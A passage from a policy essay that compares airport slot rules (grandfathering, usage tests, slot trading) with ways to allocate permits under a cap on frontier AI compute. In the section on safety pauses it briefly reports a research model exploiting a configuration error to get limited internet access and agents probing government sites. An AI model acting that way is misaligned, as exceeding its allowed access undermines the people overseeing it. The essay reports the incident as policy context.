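Airlines need continuity more than AI developers do. A flight between two full airports needs a departure slot at one and an arrival slot at the other, so an airline that had to reapply for all its slots twice a year could never be sure that its timetable would fit together. A training run needs no matching permit in another country, but it may last for months, and a developer that lost its permits halfway through would waste a lot of money. That is a good reason to let developers finish their runs, but not to let them keep their shares for decades.

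Airlines also say they need secure slots before they will buy aircraft and train crews for a new route. Data centres are at least as big a commitment. But the CMA pointed out that an airline can sell an aircraft or move it to another route. Chips are similarly flexible, since a developer with fewer permits could use them to serve customers or rent them out. If a cap made every developer look for customers at once, the price of inference would presumably fall and some investments would still lose money, but the losses should be much smaller than if the chips were useless.

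A better argument is that a cap might be politically impossible unless incumbents keep most of what they have. The leading developers have the most to lose from a cap and the most money to fight it with, and some might move abroad. Governments faced a similar problem with carbon. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, note that the European Union, China, California and South Korea all distribute carbon allowances free, largely to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. They expect similar moves, which they call "AI leakage", if a government made AI companies pay for compute allowances.

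Entrenchment might have some safety benefits. Inspectors can get to know five developers better than fifty, and a developer with a guaranteed share has less need to grab compute before its rivals do. But being large in 2026 doesn't make a developer careful, and Bornstein and Bedi worry that a handful of companies could end up with very advanced AI and nobody able to check them. A regulator that wants careful developers would do better to test for care than to rely on size.

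### Racing for a larger baseline

Grandfathering also gives developers a reason to use more compute before the cap starts. Suppose five developers each use 100 units of frontier compute a year. The government announces that from next year it will divide a cap of 250 units in proportion to this year's use, so each developer expects 50. If one of them doubles its use to 200, it would get a third of the cap, or 83 units, so one year of extra training would give it 33 more units in every later year.

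The other four would drop to 42 units each, which gives them a strong reason to double as well. If they all do, each will get 50 again. The only lasting effect is that the industry has done twice as much frontier training in the last year before the cap, when the government presumably already thought the existing pace was dangerous. This seems to me the most serious safety objection to grandfathering. Developers might even start increasing their training before a cap is announced, as soon as they think one is likely.

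One remedy is to use a baseline year that is already over, such as 2025, which predates most of the debate about pacing. Developers could not raise their share by training more models, but the baseline would be out of date. Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent Colossus 1 added about a quarter to the compute Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of 2025, and a company founded after 2025 would get nothing. The regulator could average several past years to reduce the effect of an unusual one, but this would favour companies that were large early over those that grew fast.

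Records would also be a problem, because development counts towards the baseline and inference does not. A developer would want to classify as much of its past computing as possible as development, then as little as possible once the cap began. The regulator should at least require the same definition of development for the baseline and the cap.

### Schiphol's attempt to shrink

A compute regulator may need to lower its cap after it has given out rights. The Dutch government tried this at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which had about 500,000 flights a year. The government wanted to cut flights by 12%, to 440,000, according to Air Freight News, and planned an interim limit of 460,000.

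| Date | Decision | Limit on flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Government plans a cut | 440,000 (planned) |
| April 2023 | Court blocks the interim limit | 500,000 |
| July 2023 | Appeal court allows the interim limit | 460,000 (planned) |
| November 2023 | Government suspends the plan | 500,000 |
| July 2024 | Supreme Court overturns the appeal ruling | 500,000 |
| November 2025 | New decree takes effect | 478,000 |
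| March 2026 | Council of State annuls the decree | None |
| November 2026 | Replacement decree takes effect | 478,000 |

DW's *Dutch court blocks plans to cut Schiphol Airport flights* (2023) reports that KLM, Delta, easyJet and other airlines sued in March 2023. They won the first round because the government had skipped the balanced approach, a procedure in European law that requires a government to consider quieter aircraft, land-use planning and different flight procedures before it restricts the number of flights. The judge also ruled against a residents' foundation that wanted fewer flights, according to the court's own notice, Rechtspraak's *The State may not reduce the number of flights at Schiphol* (2023).

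Airlines also complained that the government had no method for deciding whose slots to take. IATA's *Schipol Airport* (2023) objected that airlines would lose slots they held under grandfather rights and that there was no precedent for taking them fairly.

After the appeal court let the plan go ahead, the coordinator protected historic rights as far as it could, so the cut fell on airlines that had none. JetBlue, an American airline, had started flying to Amsterdam only in August 2023. That autumn it learned it would have no slots the following summer. JetBlue had brought new competition to transatlantic routes, so this was about the worst place to cut for passengers.

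The US government objected that the plan broke the US-EU air transport agreement, and threatened to retaliate against Dutch airlines. The European Commission also had doubts about the plan's legality. The Dutch government suspended the plan in November 2023, and JetBlue kept flying. Travmagazine reports that the Supreme Court later confirmed that the government had to use the balanced approach.

The government followed the procedure and set a limit of 478,000 flights. The limit affected airlines through Schiphol, which had to take it into account when declaring how many slots it had for the winter, according to Raad van State (2026), the official summary of the next ruling. Residents, airlines and the airport all had reasons to dislike the number. In March 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the decree because the ministry had drafted it carelessly and not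 justified it properly, according to TerraDaily's *Court quashes flight limits at Amsterdam airport* (2026). Schiphol then had no limit on total flights, although Travel Extra's *Dutch Council of State annuls Schiphol flight cap* (2026) reports that a limit on night flights remained.

*Nieuw Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol van kracht* (2026), from Transport Online, reports that the replacement decree has the same limit of 478,000, including at most 27,000 at night. After four years, the government has cut the limit by 4.4%, just over a third of what it planned. Even this cut may not last, because the airport can return to 500,000 in steps if total noise keeps falling, as Transport Online reported in October. *Hof laat MAA wegkomen met vliegen zonder natuurvergunning* (2026), from the campaign site SchipholWatch, reports that residents and environmental groups have already gone to court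 against the new decree.

Grandfathering was only partly to blame. The government lost in the Supreme Court over procedure and in the Council of State over its drafting and reasoning. Neither court decided that an airline owns its slots forever, and a compute regulator would work under different laws. But historic rights meant that some airline had a claim to every flight the government removed, and because there was no method for sharing out the loss, newcomers stood to bear it first.

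Delay would matter far more for compute than for airport slots. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, they would cancel out a 12% cut in less than two months. A regulator that needed four years to make each reduction would achieve almost nothing.

The regulator should therefore settle how cuts work before it gives out the first permit. The simplest way is to define each developer's right as a percentage of the cap rather than a fixed number of FLOP. If the cap falls by 12%, every developer's permits fall by 12%, and no official has to choose who loses. This would be awkward at an airport, where an airline with one daily flight cannot give up 12% of it. FLOP are easier to divide, but a small developer with barely enough for a frontier training run would fall short after the cut. The regulator could exempt the smallest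 holders without cutting the others' permits much further. If the smallest held a tenth of all permits, the others would give up 13.3% instead of 12%.

### Rights that expire or shrink

The Department for Transport has considered giving historic rights to new slots a fixed duration. The CMA supports the idea, mentions 15 years as an example, and would consider extending it to existing slots. Fifteen years might suit an airline that has to pay for aircraft, but it would be far too long in AI. Two or three years would make more sense, because that is long enough to plan and finish a large training run.

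If all the permits expired on the same day, though, developers would rush to finish training before then, and the regulator would have to reallocate the industry's compute all at once. The regulator could stagger the expiry dates so that a third of each developer's permits expired each year.

A yearly withdrawal is smoother still. If the regulator took back 10% of every developer's remaining permits each year, incumbents would hold 90% of their original amount after one year, 59% after five and 35% after ten. At 20% a year, they would hold 33% after five. The CMA has proposed something similar for airports, with a proportion of existing slots auctioned periodically. Incumbents could win back some of the compute by competing for it under whatever rule the regulator used for the pool.

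The regulator could use the same withdrawal to tighten the cap. If it took back 10% of permits in a year and wanted to reduce the cap by 4%, it could cancel four of every hundred permits and put the other six in the pool. Developers would know the most they could lose in a year, and the regulator could tighten the cap without a new dispute over whose permits to take. A rate of 10% might be too slow, since a newcomer with a much better method could still wait years for a competitive amount. But some rate above zero, fixed from the start, seems clearly better than a promise to review developers' shares later.

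### Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark

Carbon markets have another way to give out free permits, which Bornstein and Bedi want to adapt for AI. They first describe ordinary grandfathering as A = γ × H, where A is a company's allowance, H is its past emissions and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the allowance over time. They prefer a benchmark:

A = O × B × C

In their version for AI, O is the number of FLOP a company uses, B is a standard for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment, normally 1. The regulator could set C lower for a company that had broken the rules or behaved monopolistically. The allowance, A, is an amount of power, so a company can perform F = A / E FLOP, where E is the power it uses per FLOP.

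Suppose two companies each used 100 units of compute, C is 1, and the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of compute. Both get an allowance of 90 units of power. If the first company needs only 0.6 units of power per unit of compute, it can run 150 units of compute, or run 100 and sell the remaining 30 units of its allowance. If the second needs 1.2, it can run 75 and has to buy allowances to run more. Unlike grandfathering, the scheme rewards companies for becoming more efficient.

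Bornstein and Bedi designed their cap to save energy and help smaller companies, not to ration frontier compute. They apply it only to inference because they think a general cap on development would be too harsh. If it were used for frontier compute, developers would earn more FLOP by using less energy per FLOP, which does nothing to make a model safer. The total isn't fixed either, because allowances grow when companies' use grows.

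It would also help newcomers less than the word "benchmark" suggests. O is the company's own use, so a company that uses ten times as much gets ten times the allowance at the same C. Bornstein and Bedi chose this deliberately because they think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, no more than a small company. A regulator could choose a different output, such as published safety research, but it would then have to measure that output well enough to allocate billions of dollars' worth of compute based on it.

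Their mathematics does contain a useful result about free permits. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP gains −x^(−k) − ax. The first term represents performance, which improves with more compute but by less and less, at a rate that depends on k, and a is the cost of each FLOP. Without a cap-and-trade scheme the company's best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell permits at a price b per FLOP, its best choice becomes

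x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller, so the company uses less compute. The company's free allowance, F, does not appear in the formula because using a free permit means giving up the chance to sell it for b, which makes it cost as much as a bought one. In this model, a larger free allowance makes incumbents richer without changing how much they train.

Grandfathering is unfair but otherwise harmless in the model only because the model assumes that a company can trade as much as it likes at a fixed price, and that no company cares who buys its permits. Neither assumption is reliable when about five developers are competing for the same customers. An incumbent might refuse a good offer from a rival, and then the initial allocation would determine who could train a frontier model.

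### Does AI regulation protect the largest companies?

Many critics of AI regulation think large developers support it because it keeps small ones out, which is a form of regulatory capture. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks made a version of this argument about a safety bill Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. The bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

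Epoch AI's projections suggest that a fixed FLOP threshold will cover more and more models. This is a reason to change the threshold, not to drop the bill. A law could cover only models within a tenth of the largest training run, or only companies with very large revenues, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for its heaviest duties.

Defenders of regulation can also answer that paperwork doesn't keep newcomers away from the frontier. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the AI Act, before certification and some other costs. They consider this a real barrier for start-ups, and it may be for a company of four people, but it is negligible for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

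A bill could be gentle on its author and still burden smaller companies, so it is less convincing to reply that Anthropic's bill can't be self-serving because safety advocates criticised it as too weak. A large company's support for a rule doesn't settle much either. Airline associations represent the airlines that hold the slots, and in a joint statement in International Airport Review they praise the present slot guidelines for decades of stability. They may well be right that passengers benefit from reliable schedules.

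A compute cap with permanent grandfathering would make Sacks's charge much harder to answer. A start-up can pay a lawyer to deal with a reporting rule, but if incumbents hold all the permits and won't sell, it can't reach the frontier however much money it has. It would be shut out even if every developer that lobbied for the cap sincerely wanted to make AI safer. Developers that support a cap on safety grounds should be willing to accept permits that shrink from the first year.

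## Should developers lose the compute they do not use?

A developer should lose a permit it holds to keep compute from rivals, but not one it just hasn't fully used. Airports take a series of slots away from an airline that uses less than 80% of it, because an idle slot at a full airport is a waste. But a government that caps compute for safety presumably wants less frontier training, and a similar rule would press developers to train even when they had doubts about a model.

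### How the test counts flights

The coordinator measures use against the slots an airline holds on 31 January. If the airline with 31 Mondays at Heathrow keeps them all, it must fly 25. If it hands three back before that date, it must fly only 23 of the remaining 28, but its right for the following year covers only those 28. Cancellations after 31 January count against it unless it has an accepted excuse.

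An airline that returns a whole series of slots by the mid-January deadline faces no penalty, but it gives up its claim to them for the next year. An airline that expects one poor summer and then a recovery therefore has a reason to keep the series and fly it as cheaply as possible.

The test is stricter for short series because the number of flights required is rounded up to a whole number. An airline must fly four of five slots or six of seven, so it can cancel only once in either case. The longer minimum for summer 2027 comes from the August 2025 edition of the worldwide guidelines, and ACL will apply it at the airports it coordinates in Saudi Arabia, Australia and New Zealand (ACL, 2026). An airline with a five-week series can keep it through summer 2027 if there is no room to extend it, but it cannot claim the series for 2028 even if it flies every slot.

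The change is hard on an airline that could find only five weeks of slots at a full airport. But a month of flying is little to require for a right that never ends. A compute regulator should be equally wary of letting a short burst of training earn a lasting share. Reform was slow. ACI World's *COVID-19* (2020) listed series length as a topic for discussion seven years before the change takes effect.

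British and European rules excuse non-use for causes such as a closed airport, a strike or the grounding of an aircraft type, but not for weak demand. In 2022 the EU made it easier to grant relief for pandemics, natural disasters and widespread political unrest. The grounding of an aircraft type is the closest thing in aviation to a developer's safety pause, but it usually follows an official order that applies to every airline. An airline that had private doubts about one of its planes would have to use another plane to keep its slots.

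### Near-empty planes and small ones

The test counts flights, regardless of how many passengers they carry. Between the start of 2019 and September 2022, more than 5,000 flights to or from British airports carried no passengers. CAA data also show more than 35,000 flights with under a tenth of their seats filled. Heathrow alone accounted for 10,467 flights.

Critics blamed the slot rule, but these figures record passenger numbers, not the reasons for the flights, so they do not show that the rule caused any of them. Airlines also fly empty planes to move them to where they are needed, to collect stranded travellers or to carry cargo. For much of the period Britain had waived the test, so airlines could have kept their slots without flying. Lufthansa did blame the rule directly. In January 2022 the airline, which wanted the rule relaxed, forecast that it would need 18,000 such flights that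 winter to keep its slots.

There is better evidence that the test increases flying in general. *Competition and Welfare in Airport Slot Allocation* uses EU data to model which flights passengers choose and which routes airlines fly, and compares the present system with an approximation of an auction without the test. The test leads airlines to offer more flights, which worsens congestion. This result comes from a model, since no large European airport has permanently dropped the test, but one would expect it if airlines value their slots.

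Airlines can also save money by using a slot for a small plane. *Slot-Controlled Airports* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that flights at the three main New York airports and Washington's Reagan National were 75% more likely to use aircraft with fewer than 100 seats than flights at airports of similar size without slot controls. Planes also tended to be emptier, and airlines flew some routes unusually often. The comparison covers slot controls as a whole, so it is not clear how much of the difference comes from the usage test.

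GAO's more damaging finding was that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let each airline count all its slots at an airport together when it applied the test. An airline with 100 slots could leave 20 empty all season if it used the other 80 every day, but an airline with four could not leave even one empty, because three out of four is only 75%. The FAA also relied on figures that airlines reported themselves, and its records were too poor to show reliably which airlines had failed. GAO recommended testing each slot separately. A compute regulator that tested a developer's total use would give the largest developers the same advantage.

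Still, capacity can sit idle for reasons other than hoarding. Reagan National was running below its hourly limit mostly because private and other unscheduled flights had declined after the security restrictions of 2001. Older American data do not show a general pattern of large airlines hoarding slots either. At Chicago's O'Hare, airlines with more slots used them more intensively. At LaGuardia and Reagan National, there was generally no relationship between how many slots an airline held and how intensively it used them. Airlines with more slots did use them less at Kennedy, but probably because the biggest airlines there had operating problems.

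An airline can also keep its slots in use by lending them to a partner, which may cost less than flying an unprofitable route. *A New Era for Airport Slots*, by Toru Delibasi and Frizlen, reports that Britain has consulted on limiting slot leasing and changing the usage threshold.

### The Covid waivers

When passenger demand collapsed in March 2020, regulators in Europe and the United States suspended the test. Otherwise, airlines would have had to fly thousands of empty planes or lose slots they would need later. The EU then brought the test back with a lower threshold and returned to 80% in summer 2023.

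Suspending the test was sensible at first, but it became harder to defend once some airlines were ready to grow and others were not. Wizz Air, a low-cost carrier, wanted to expand at Gatwick while established airlines there kept slots they were not flying. JetBlue started flying to Heathrow in August 2021 with temporary slots that other airlines had given up for the season. The waivers therefore gave newcomers access they normally can't get, but no right to keep the slots.

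If several developers stopped training at once after a serious AI incident, a compute regulator would do better to excuse each developer that paused, for as long as it paused, than to grant a similar waiver to all of them. A general waiver would let every incumbent keep its full share, including those that had not stopped.

### Buying more in order to use enough

When the FAA introduced slot trading in 1985, it also required airlines to use each slot at least 65% of the time over two months. It raised this minimum to 80% in 1992, hoping that airlines would give up slots they did not need. Gale and O'Brien (2013), in *The Welfare Effects of Use-or-Lose Provisions in Markets with Dominant Firms*, found that a large firm may instead buy more.

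Their model has one large firm and many small ones. The large firm starts with capacity k, and each unit of capacity allows one unit of output. The small firms always use everything they have, but the large firm leaves some capacity idle because producing less keeps prices up. Before production starts, it can buy an amount x from the small firms. A usage rule then requires its output, q, to satisfy

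q ≥ α(k + x)

where α is the required share, such as 0.8.

Suppose the large firm has 100 units of capacity and uses 72, while the small firms have 60 and use them all. Total output is 132. An 80% rule requires the large firm to use 80 units. It could comply by producing more or selling capacity, but either would raise total output and lower the price. If instead it buys 40 units from the small firms and uses 40 more than before, it produces 112 out of a capacity of 140, which is exactly 80%. The small firms now produce 20. Total output is still 132 and 28 units are still idle, but the large firm's share of output has risen from 55% to 85%.

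This is what happens in the model when all firms have the same costs. If the large firm is cheaper to run, it buys even more and total output falls. If the small firms are cheaper, output rises. The effect on total welfare also depends on how much capacity the large firm had idle, because moving production between firms changes its cost. Gale and O'Brien work out four cases in which costs are similar and the rule only just affects the large firm:

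| Who has lower costs | Large firm has little idle capacity | Large firm has much idle capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Consumers lose, total welfare falls | Consumers lose, total welfare rises |
| Small firms | Consumers gain, total welfare rises | Consumers gain, total welfare falls |

A regulator would have to know the firms' costs to tell which case applies. The results are similar with two large firms instead of one. GCER (2012), a summary from Georgetown University's economic research centre, concludes that such rules "may be ineffectual or worse".

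*Optimal Use-it-or-lose-it Rules for Airport Slot Management* (Czerny, 2018) offers a more encouraging model, in which an incumbent airline faces a newcomer in a second period, when newcomers have priority for available slots. The incumbent prefers a weaker usage requirement than is best for welfare. Developers who lobbied for a low usage threshold might therefore be protecting their position against newcomers as well as their freedom to pause.

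Neither model fits compute well, because both treat more output as good for customers, whereas a government that caps frontier training is worried about the output. If developers could trade permits, a large one might pass the test by buying out smaller ones, which would make it harder for new developers to enter. Without trading, it would have to train more to pass.

### When a developer stops for safety

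The cap on total compute would be a guess, because nobody knows what total is safe. A developer that stops a run may have learned something about its model that the regulator did not know when it set the cap. It would therefore be unconvincing to defend the test by saying that the government has already chosen a safe total and shouldn't mind if developers use all of it.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said during the pause that it expected to have to stop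 again as AI develops.

Counting both end dates, the pause lasted 12 days. An 80% test over a 31-week airport season would allow 43 idle days, so OpenAI would not have lost a permit because of the pause alone. Over the two-month period in the American rule, the allowance would be just over 12 days, and OpenAI would have had almost no idle days left for another problem. A longer period is safer. But if the regulator counted FLOP instead of days, a developer could make up for a pause by training faster afterwards, and might hurry when it ought to be careful.

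Longer delays would be a bigger problem. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. If a developer had planned to use 30% of its annual permit on such a run and postponed the run until the next year, it would use at most 70% and fail the test.

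OpenAI has since said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A usage test could add to that disadvantage by making only the developer that paused lose future compute.

The regulator would also have to decide whether safety work counts as use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes monitoring that could take up a fifth of a developer's compute. If monitoring required permits but only training counted towards the test, a developer could use its entire 20% allowance on monitoring and have nothing left for a pause.

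### What an unnecessary run is worth

Suppose a permit is worth $45 million a year to its holder for the next five years. At a 10% discount rate, its value today in millions of dollars is

45 × (1 − 1.1^(−5)) / 0.10 ≈ 171

If the developer has no good use for the permit this year but would lose all five years by failing the test, it would pay up to $171 million for a run it does not need. If it had to do this every year, it would pay at most $45 million each time, because the permit would bring in no more than that per year. The incentive to waste compute is therefore strongest during a temporary lull, such as a safety pause.

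A developer that has already used 70% of its permit also needs to pay for only another 10%, not a full year of training, to keep the whole permit. The regulator could weaken this incentive by taking back only the shortfall below 80%. A developer that used 79% would then lose one percentage point of its permit, worth about $1.7 million, and would have much less reason to start a training run just to reach the threshold.

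An airline gets little from an empty flight except keeping the slot, but a developer that has to use its compute anyway may as well try to build a better model. The training run could make commercial sense even if nobody would have started it without the rule. If the developer had already stopped training because a model worried it, it would have a financial incentive of up to $171 million to decide that the problem was fixed.

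### Excuses, fees and refunds

The regulator could keep the usage test and excuse safety pauses, as aviation excuses the grounding of an aircraft type, but it would be difficult to decide which pauses are genuine. The Next Web notes that when OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue and pointed to a 186-page risk report. If two leading developers can disagree about whether a pause is necessary, a regulator will often be unsure too. Any developer about to fail the test could also claim a safety concern to keep its compute.

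Safety documents might help a regulator tell a real safety pause from hoarding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a developer could not lawfully continue without an adequate safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, not having one would be a reasonable excuse for leaving compute unused. But a developer could leave the document unfinished on purpose, so the regulator should also look at what else the developer is doing. One that claims a safety pause for half its permit while training a very similar model with the other half is probably hoarding.

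A holding fee needs less judgement. The regulator would charge for every permit each year, whether or not the developer used it, so the developer would have no reason to run something just to protect its permit. At $20 million a year, a developer that expected to earn $45 million from a permit would keep it, and one that had no use for it for several years would hand it back. However, an incumbent might pay $20 million to keep a serious competitor out, while a newcomer without revenue would struggle to pay. A rate that rose with the holder's share of the cap would help with both problems.

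Refunds would encourage developers to return permits early, which matters because a permit with three months left is useless for a six-month training run. The refund could be full before the year starts and shrink each month after that. Airlines normally give up next year's claim to a series of slots when they return it, but the Covid waivers let them return slots and keep the claim. A compute regulator could temporarily let developers do the same with permits.

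A regulator that lets developers return unused compute would have to decide what happens to it. If a rival gets it, a safety pause at one developer moves training to another. If nobody gets it, an incumbent can deny compute to rivals by calling every return a safety pause. One solution is to make the developer choose between returning the permit to the pool for a refund and declaring a safety pause. During a pause, nobody would use the compute, and the developer would get no refund but would keep its claim for the next year. An honest developer would lose some money by pausing, though far less than under a usage test, and a developer that falsely declared a pause would lose the refund too. Compute left unused during a pause should expire, so that developers cannot save it for a larger run later.

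Fees and refunds won't stop a rich developer determined to shut out competitors, so the regulator would also need the power to take away hoarded permits. American electricity regulation offers a precedent. Gale and O'Brien note that if a customer harms competition by withholding transmission capacity, the federal regulator may make it return the capacity to the transmission company. Proving such harm could take years, which would be too slow for AI.

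Sydney airport has a more practical standard. ACL's list of slot misuse there includes applying for slots "without reasonably practicable plans" to use them and failing to return certain unused slots. A compute regulator could ask whether a developer owns or has rented enough chips to use its permits, and whether it has turned down reasonable offers for those permits. These questions are much easier to answer than whether the developer meant to harm a rival.

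A regulator that withdrew 10% of permits every year, as suggested earlier, would have less need for a use-it-or-lose-it rule than an airport does. Newcomers could get compute even if every incumbent used its permits in full, so the regulator could choose not to take further permits from a developer that had paused.

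## Should permits be bought and sold?

A regulator should let developers trade permits, but it should not count on trading to bring in newcomers. Trading has put many airport slots to better use and has let a few rich airlines into Heathrow. It has also helped Heathrow's largest slot holder grow, and airlines have often preferred to trade with partners. There are only about five large frontier developers, so a seller would nearly always know which competitor it was strengthening.

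### The American buy-sell rule

The United States began limiting flights at its busiest airports in 1968. At first, a committee of the airlines serving each airport divided the slots, and any change needed everyone's agreement. After deregulation in the late 1970s, new airlines wanted slots, and some committees deadlocked. The FAA responded with the buy-sell rule of 1985, which took effect in April 1986. It covered domestic slots at Kennedy and LaGuardia in New York, O'Hare in Chicago and National (now Reagan National) in Washington. A holder could sell or lease a slot at any price and for any length of time, and the buyer did not have to be an airline.

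The US government set out the case for trading in a note for the OECD's *Roundtable Discussion on Competition Issues in the Allocation of Airport Take-off, Landing* (1997). If airlines can only swap slots, the airline that would make the best use of a slot may have nothing suitable to offer for it, and an airline founded after the first allocation has no slots to offer. Brueckner (2009), in *Airport Congestion Management*, compares free allocation followed by trading to cap-and-trade for pollution.

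The same note explains why a newcomer might still fail to buy the slots it needs. Business travellers want several flights a day, so the newcomer needs a package of slots at good times, perhaps from several sellers at once. The seller also knows who is bidding and can guess the route, so it can ask the airline that earns most on that route for a higher offer. That airline might pay it even without any particular plan for the slots.

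*Empirical Analysis of Airport Slot Trading in the U.S.* (Fukui 2009) classified the trades at the four airports from September 1994 to July 1999. Airlines are related if they have common owners, shared flight codes or a feeder arrangement.

| Transaction | Slots sold | Slots leased |
|---|---|---|
| Between related airlines | 122 | 3,611 |
| Between rival airlines | 42 | 1,617 |
| From financial institutions to airlines | 309 | 141 |
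| Other | 42 | 4 |
| Total | 515 | 5,373 |

Airlines sold 42 slots to their rivals in almost five years, about 1% of the slots at these airports. New entrants bought 209 slots from all sellers, but only seven were at O'Hare and none were at LaGuardia. They bought all 33 slots sold at Kennedy, 31 of them from related airlines.

Leasing was more open to rivals, who got 30% of the leased slots and, because they kept them for longer, about 42% of the leased days. But after allowing for differences such as airlines' size and income, Fukui found that an airline leased fewer slot-days per quarter to a rival than to a related airline. The gap was 46% at Kennedy, 47% at LaGuardia and 73% at O'Hare, with no clear gap at National. Airlines seem to have been avoiding competitors, and there was little sign that they discriminated against new or small airlines as such.

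The data do not include prices, so rivals may simply have offered less. *An empirical analysis of airport slot trading in the United States* (Fukui, 2010) calls the results mixed and concludes that the right remedy depends on the airport. Some other evidence counts against the theory that dominant airlines lease slots to weak competitors to keep out strong ones. Federal Trade Commission staff tested this theory with data from the early 1990s and found that the largest airlines at all four airports leased in more slots than they leased out, according to the US note to the OECD. However, an airline that is short of slots could still avoid leasing to rivals whenever it has some to spare.

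Congress sided with the newcomers. Starting in 1994, it let the government exempt flights from the slot limits, and in 2000 it voted to phase out the limits at three of the four airports. Delays at LaGuardia and O'Hare then rose sharply. If newcomers could not buy compute permits, they would presumably ask for exemptions too, and each exemption would raise the cap.

### Swapping a good slot for a useless one

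European law let airlines exchange slots one for one but did not provide for selling them. British airlines found a way to do both at once:

1. The buyer gets hold of a slot that hardly anyone wants, for example one late at night.
2. The buyer and seller exchange slots, and the coordinator confirms that the airport can handle the change.
3. The buyer pays the seller for the difference in value.
4. The seller gives the unwanted slot back to the pool.

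A lease works the same way, except that the airlines agree to reverse the exchange later. ACL, the British coordinator, has created "dummy slots" for these exchanges, according to the Court of Appeal in *R (Monarch Airlines Ltd) v Airport Coordination Ltd* (2017). Some of them cannot be used without further steps because they do not include permission for an actual flight.

In the test case, Air UK gave British Airways the Heathrow slots it had used for flights to Guernsey. In return, it received the same number of less useful slots and, very probably, money. Guernsey's transport board called this a disguised sale. In 1999 the High Court ruled that a payment did not turn an exchange into a sale, and that ACL had no duty to investigate whether Air UK meant to use the slots it received. According to European Voice (1999), the European Commission had been arguing that slot sales were prohibited.

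The Commission later proposed requiring both airlines in an exchange to promise to use the slots they received, which would have ended the practice. National governments left the clause out of the 2004 law. In *On the application of Regulation (EEC) No 95/93 on common rules* (2008), the Commission said it would not act against countries that allowed such exchanges openly. It reasoned that without an open market, an airline may not notice that its slot is worth far more to someone else. *Proposed Changes To The Rules On Airport Slots*, a legal commentary, describes this acceptance as grudging and adds that trading had helped American airlines get into Heathrow after a treaty opened the transatlantic routes to them.

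Spain banned slot trading. At Orly in Paris, airlines could not disguise a sale as a swap for a useless slot, because an absolute limit on the number of slots meant that no useless ones could be created, according to the European Commission (2011). A compute cap would also be absolute, but a developer could still get around a ban on trading by training a model under its own permits and selling the finished model to a rival. It would be better to allow open trades that the regulator can see and refuse.

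### Who got Heathrow's slots

Transfers at Heathrow rose from 42 in 2000 to 526 in 2012. These seem to be weekly slots, since FlightGlobal's *Regulations set to change secondary slots* reports only 23 transactions in summer 2012. If so, the 2012 figure equals about 38 daily return flights. Even that overstates the market, since in the European Commission's list for summer 2010, half of the 407 weekly slots that changed hands at Heathrow moved among Lufthansa and airlines it wholly or partly owned.

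Newspapers and analysts have reported prices for some of the sales:

| Year | Buyer | Seller | Price per daily pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | British Airways | Air UK | £3.9 million |
| 2004 | Virgin Atlantic | Flybe | £5 million |
| 2004 | Qantas | Flybe | £10 million |
| 2008 | Continental | GB Airways, Alitalia and Air France | £26 million |
| 2015 | American | SAS | $60 million |
| 2016 | Oman Air | Air France-KLM | $75 million |

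The 2016 price, for an early-morning arrival, was a record, and few sales with known prices have followed. *Slot Asset Values Exist Without Excess Airline Returns* (2026), a submission from British Airways' owner, International Airlines Group, counts fewer than three daily slot pairs in 2017, one in 2020, one in 2024 and none in the other years to 2025. Grant Thornton found that the annual profit implied by three sales from 2020 to 2024 was 41% lower on average than for five earlier ones. The pandemic may explain the difference, or the later slots may have been at worse times.

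When the High Court allowed paid exchanges, some people feared that powerful airlines would buy up all the good slots. In Travel Weekly's *Aviation body welcomes court ruling on slots*, an airline representative replied that small carriers were under no pressure to sell. That was true, but many sold anyway. British Airways was the most frequent buyer in the early years, and it often bought from small or struggling airlines. CAPA's *Heathrow Airport's slot machine* attributes the airline's growth over that period mainly to trading. British Airways passed 50% of Heathrow's slots in 2012, when its parent company bought a competitor, bmi.

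The later buyers included several large foreign airlines, so trading allowed some entry. But Adie (2019), speaking for ACL, said that incumbents had acquired most of the slots sold and that ten years of trading had brought few new airlines or destinations to Heathrow. *Effect of slot trading on route-level competition* (Fukui, 2014) found that British trades between rivals reduced the number of competitors on a route, while trades between partners slightly increased it.

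Trading led airlines to use runway capacity more productively. Adie reports more seats per slot after sales, and in seven of the eight sales Grant Thornton examined, the buyer used the slots for a new long-haul route, while the seller had mostly used them for short European routes. Of 13 regional routes that Heathrow lost between 2006 and 2010, the European Commission traced only two to slot transfers to another airline, although critics often blame trading for the loss of regional flights.

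Trading would tend to move compute permits to the developers that can get the most capability out of each FLOP. This would make better use of the compute, but the industry would also build more capable models under the same cap. A regulator that allows trading should probably set the cap somewhat lower to compensate.

### What the highest bidder gains

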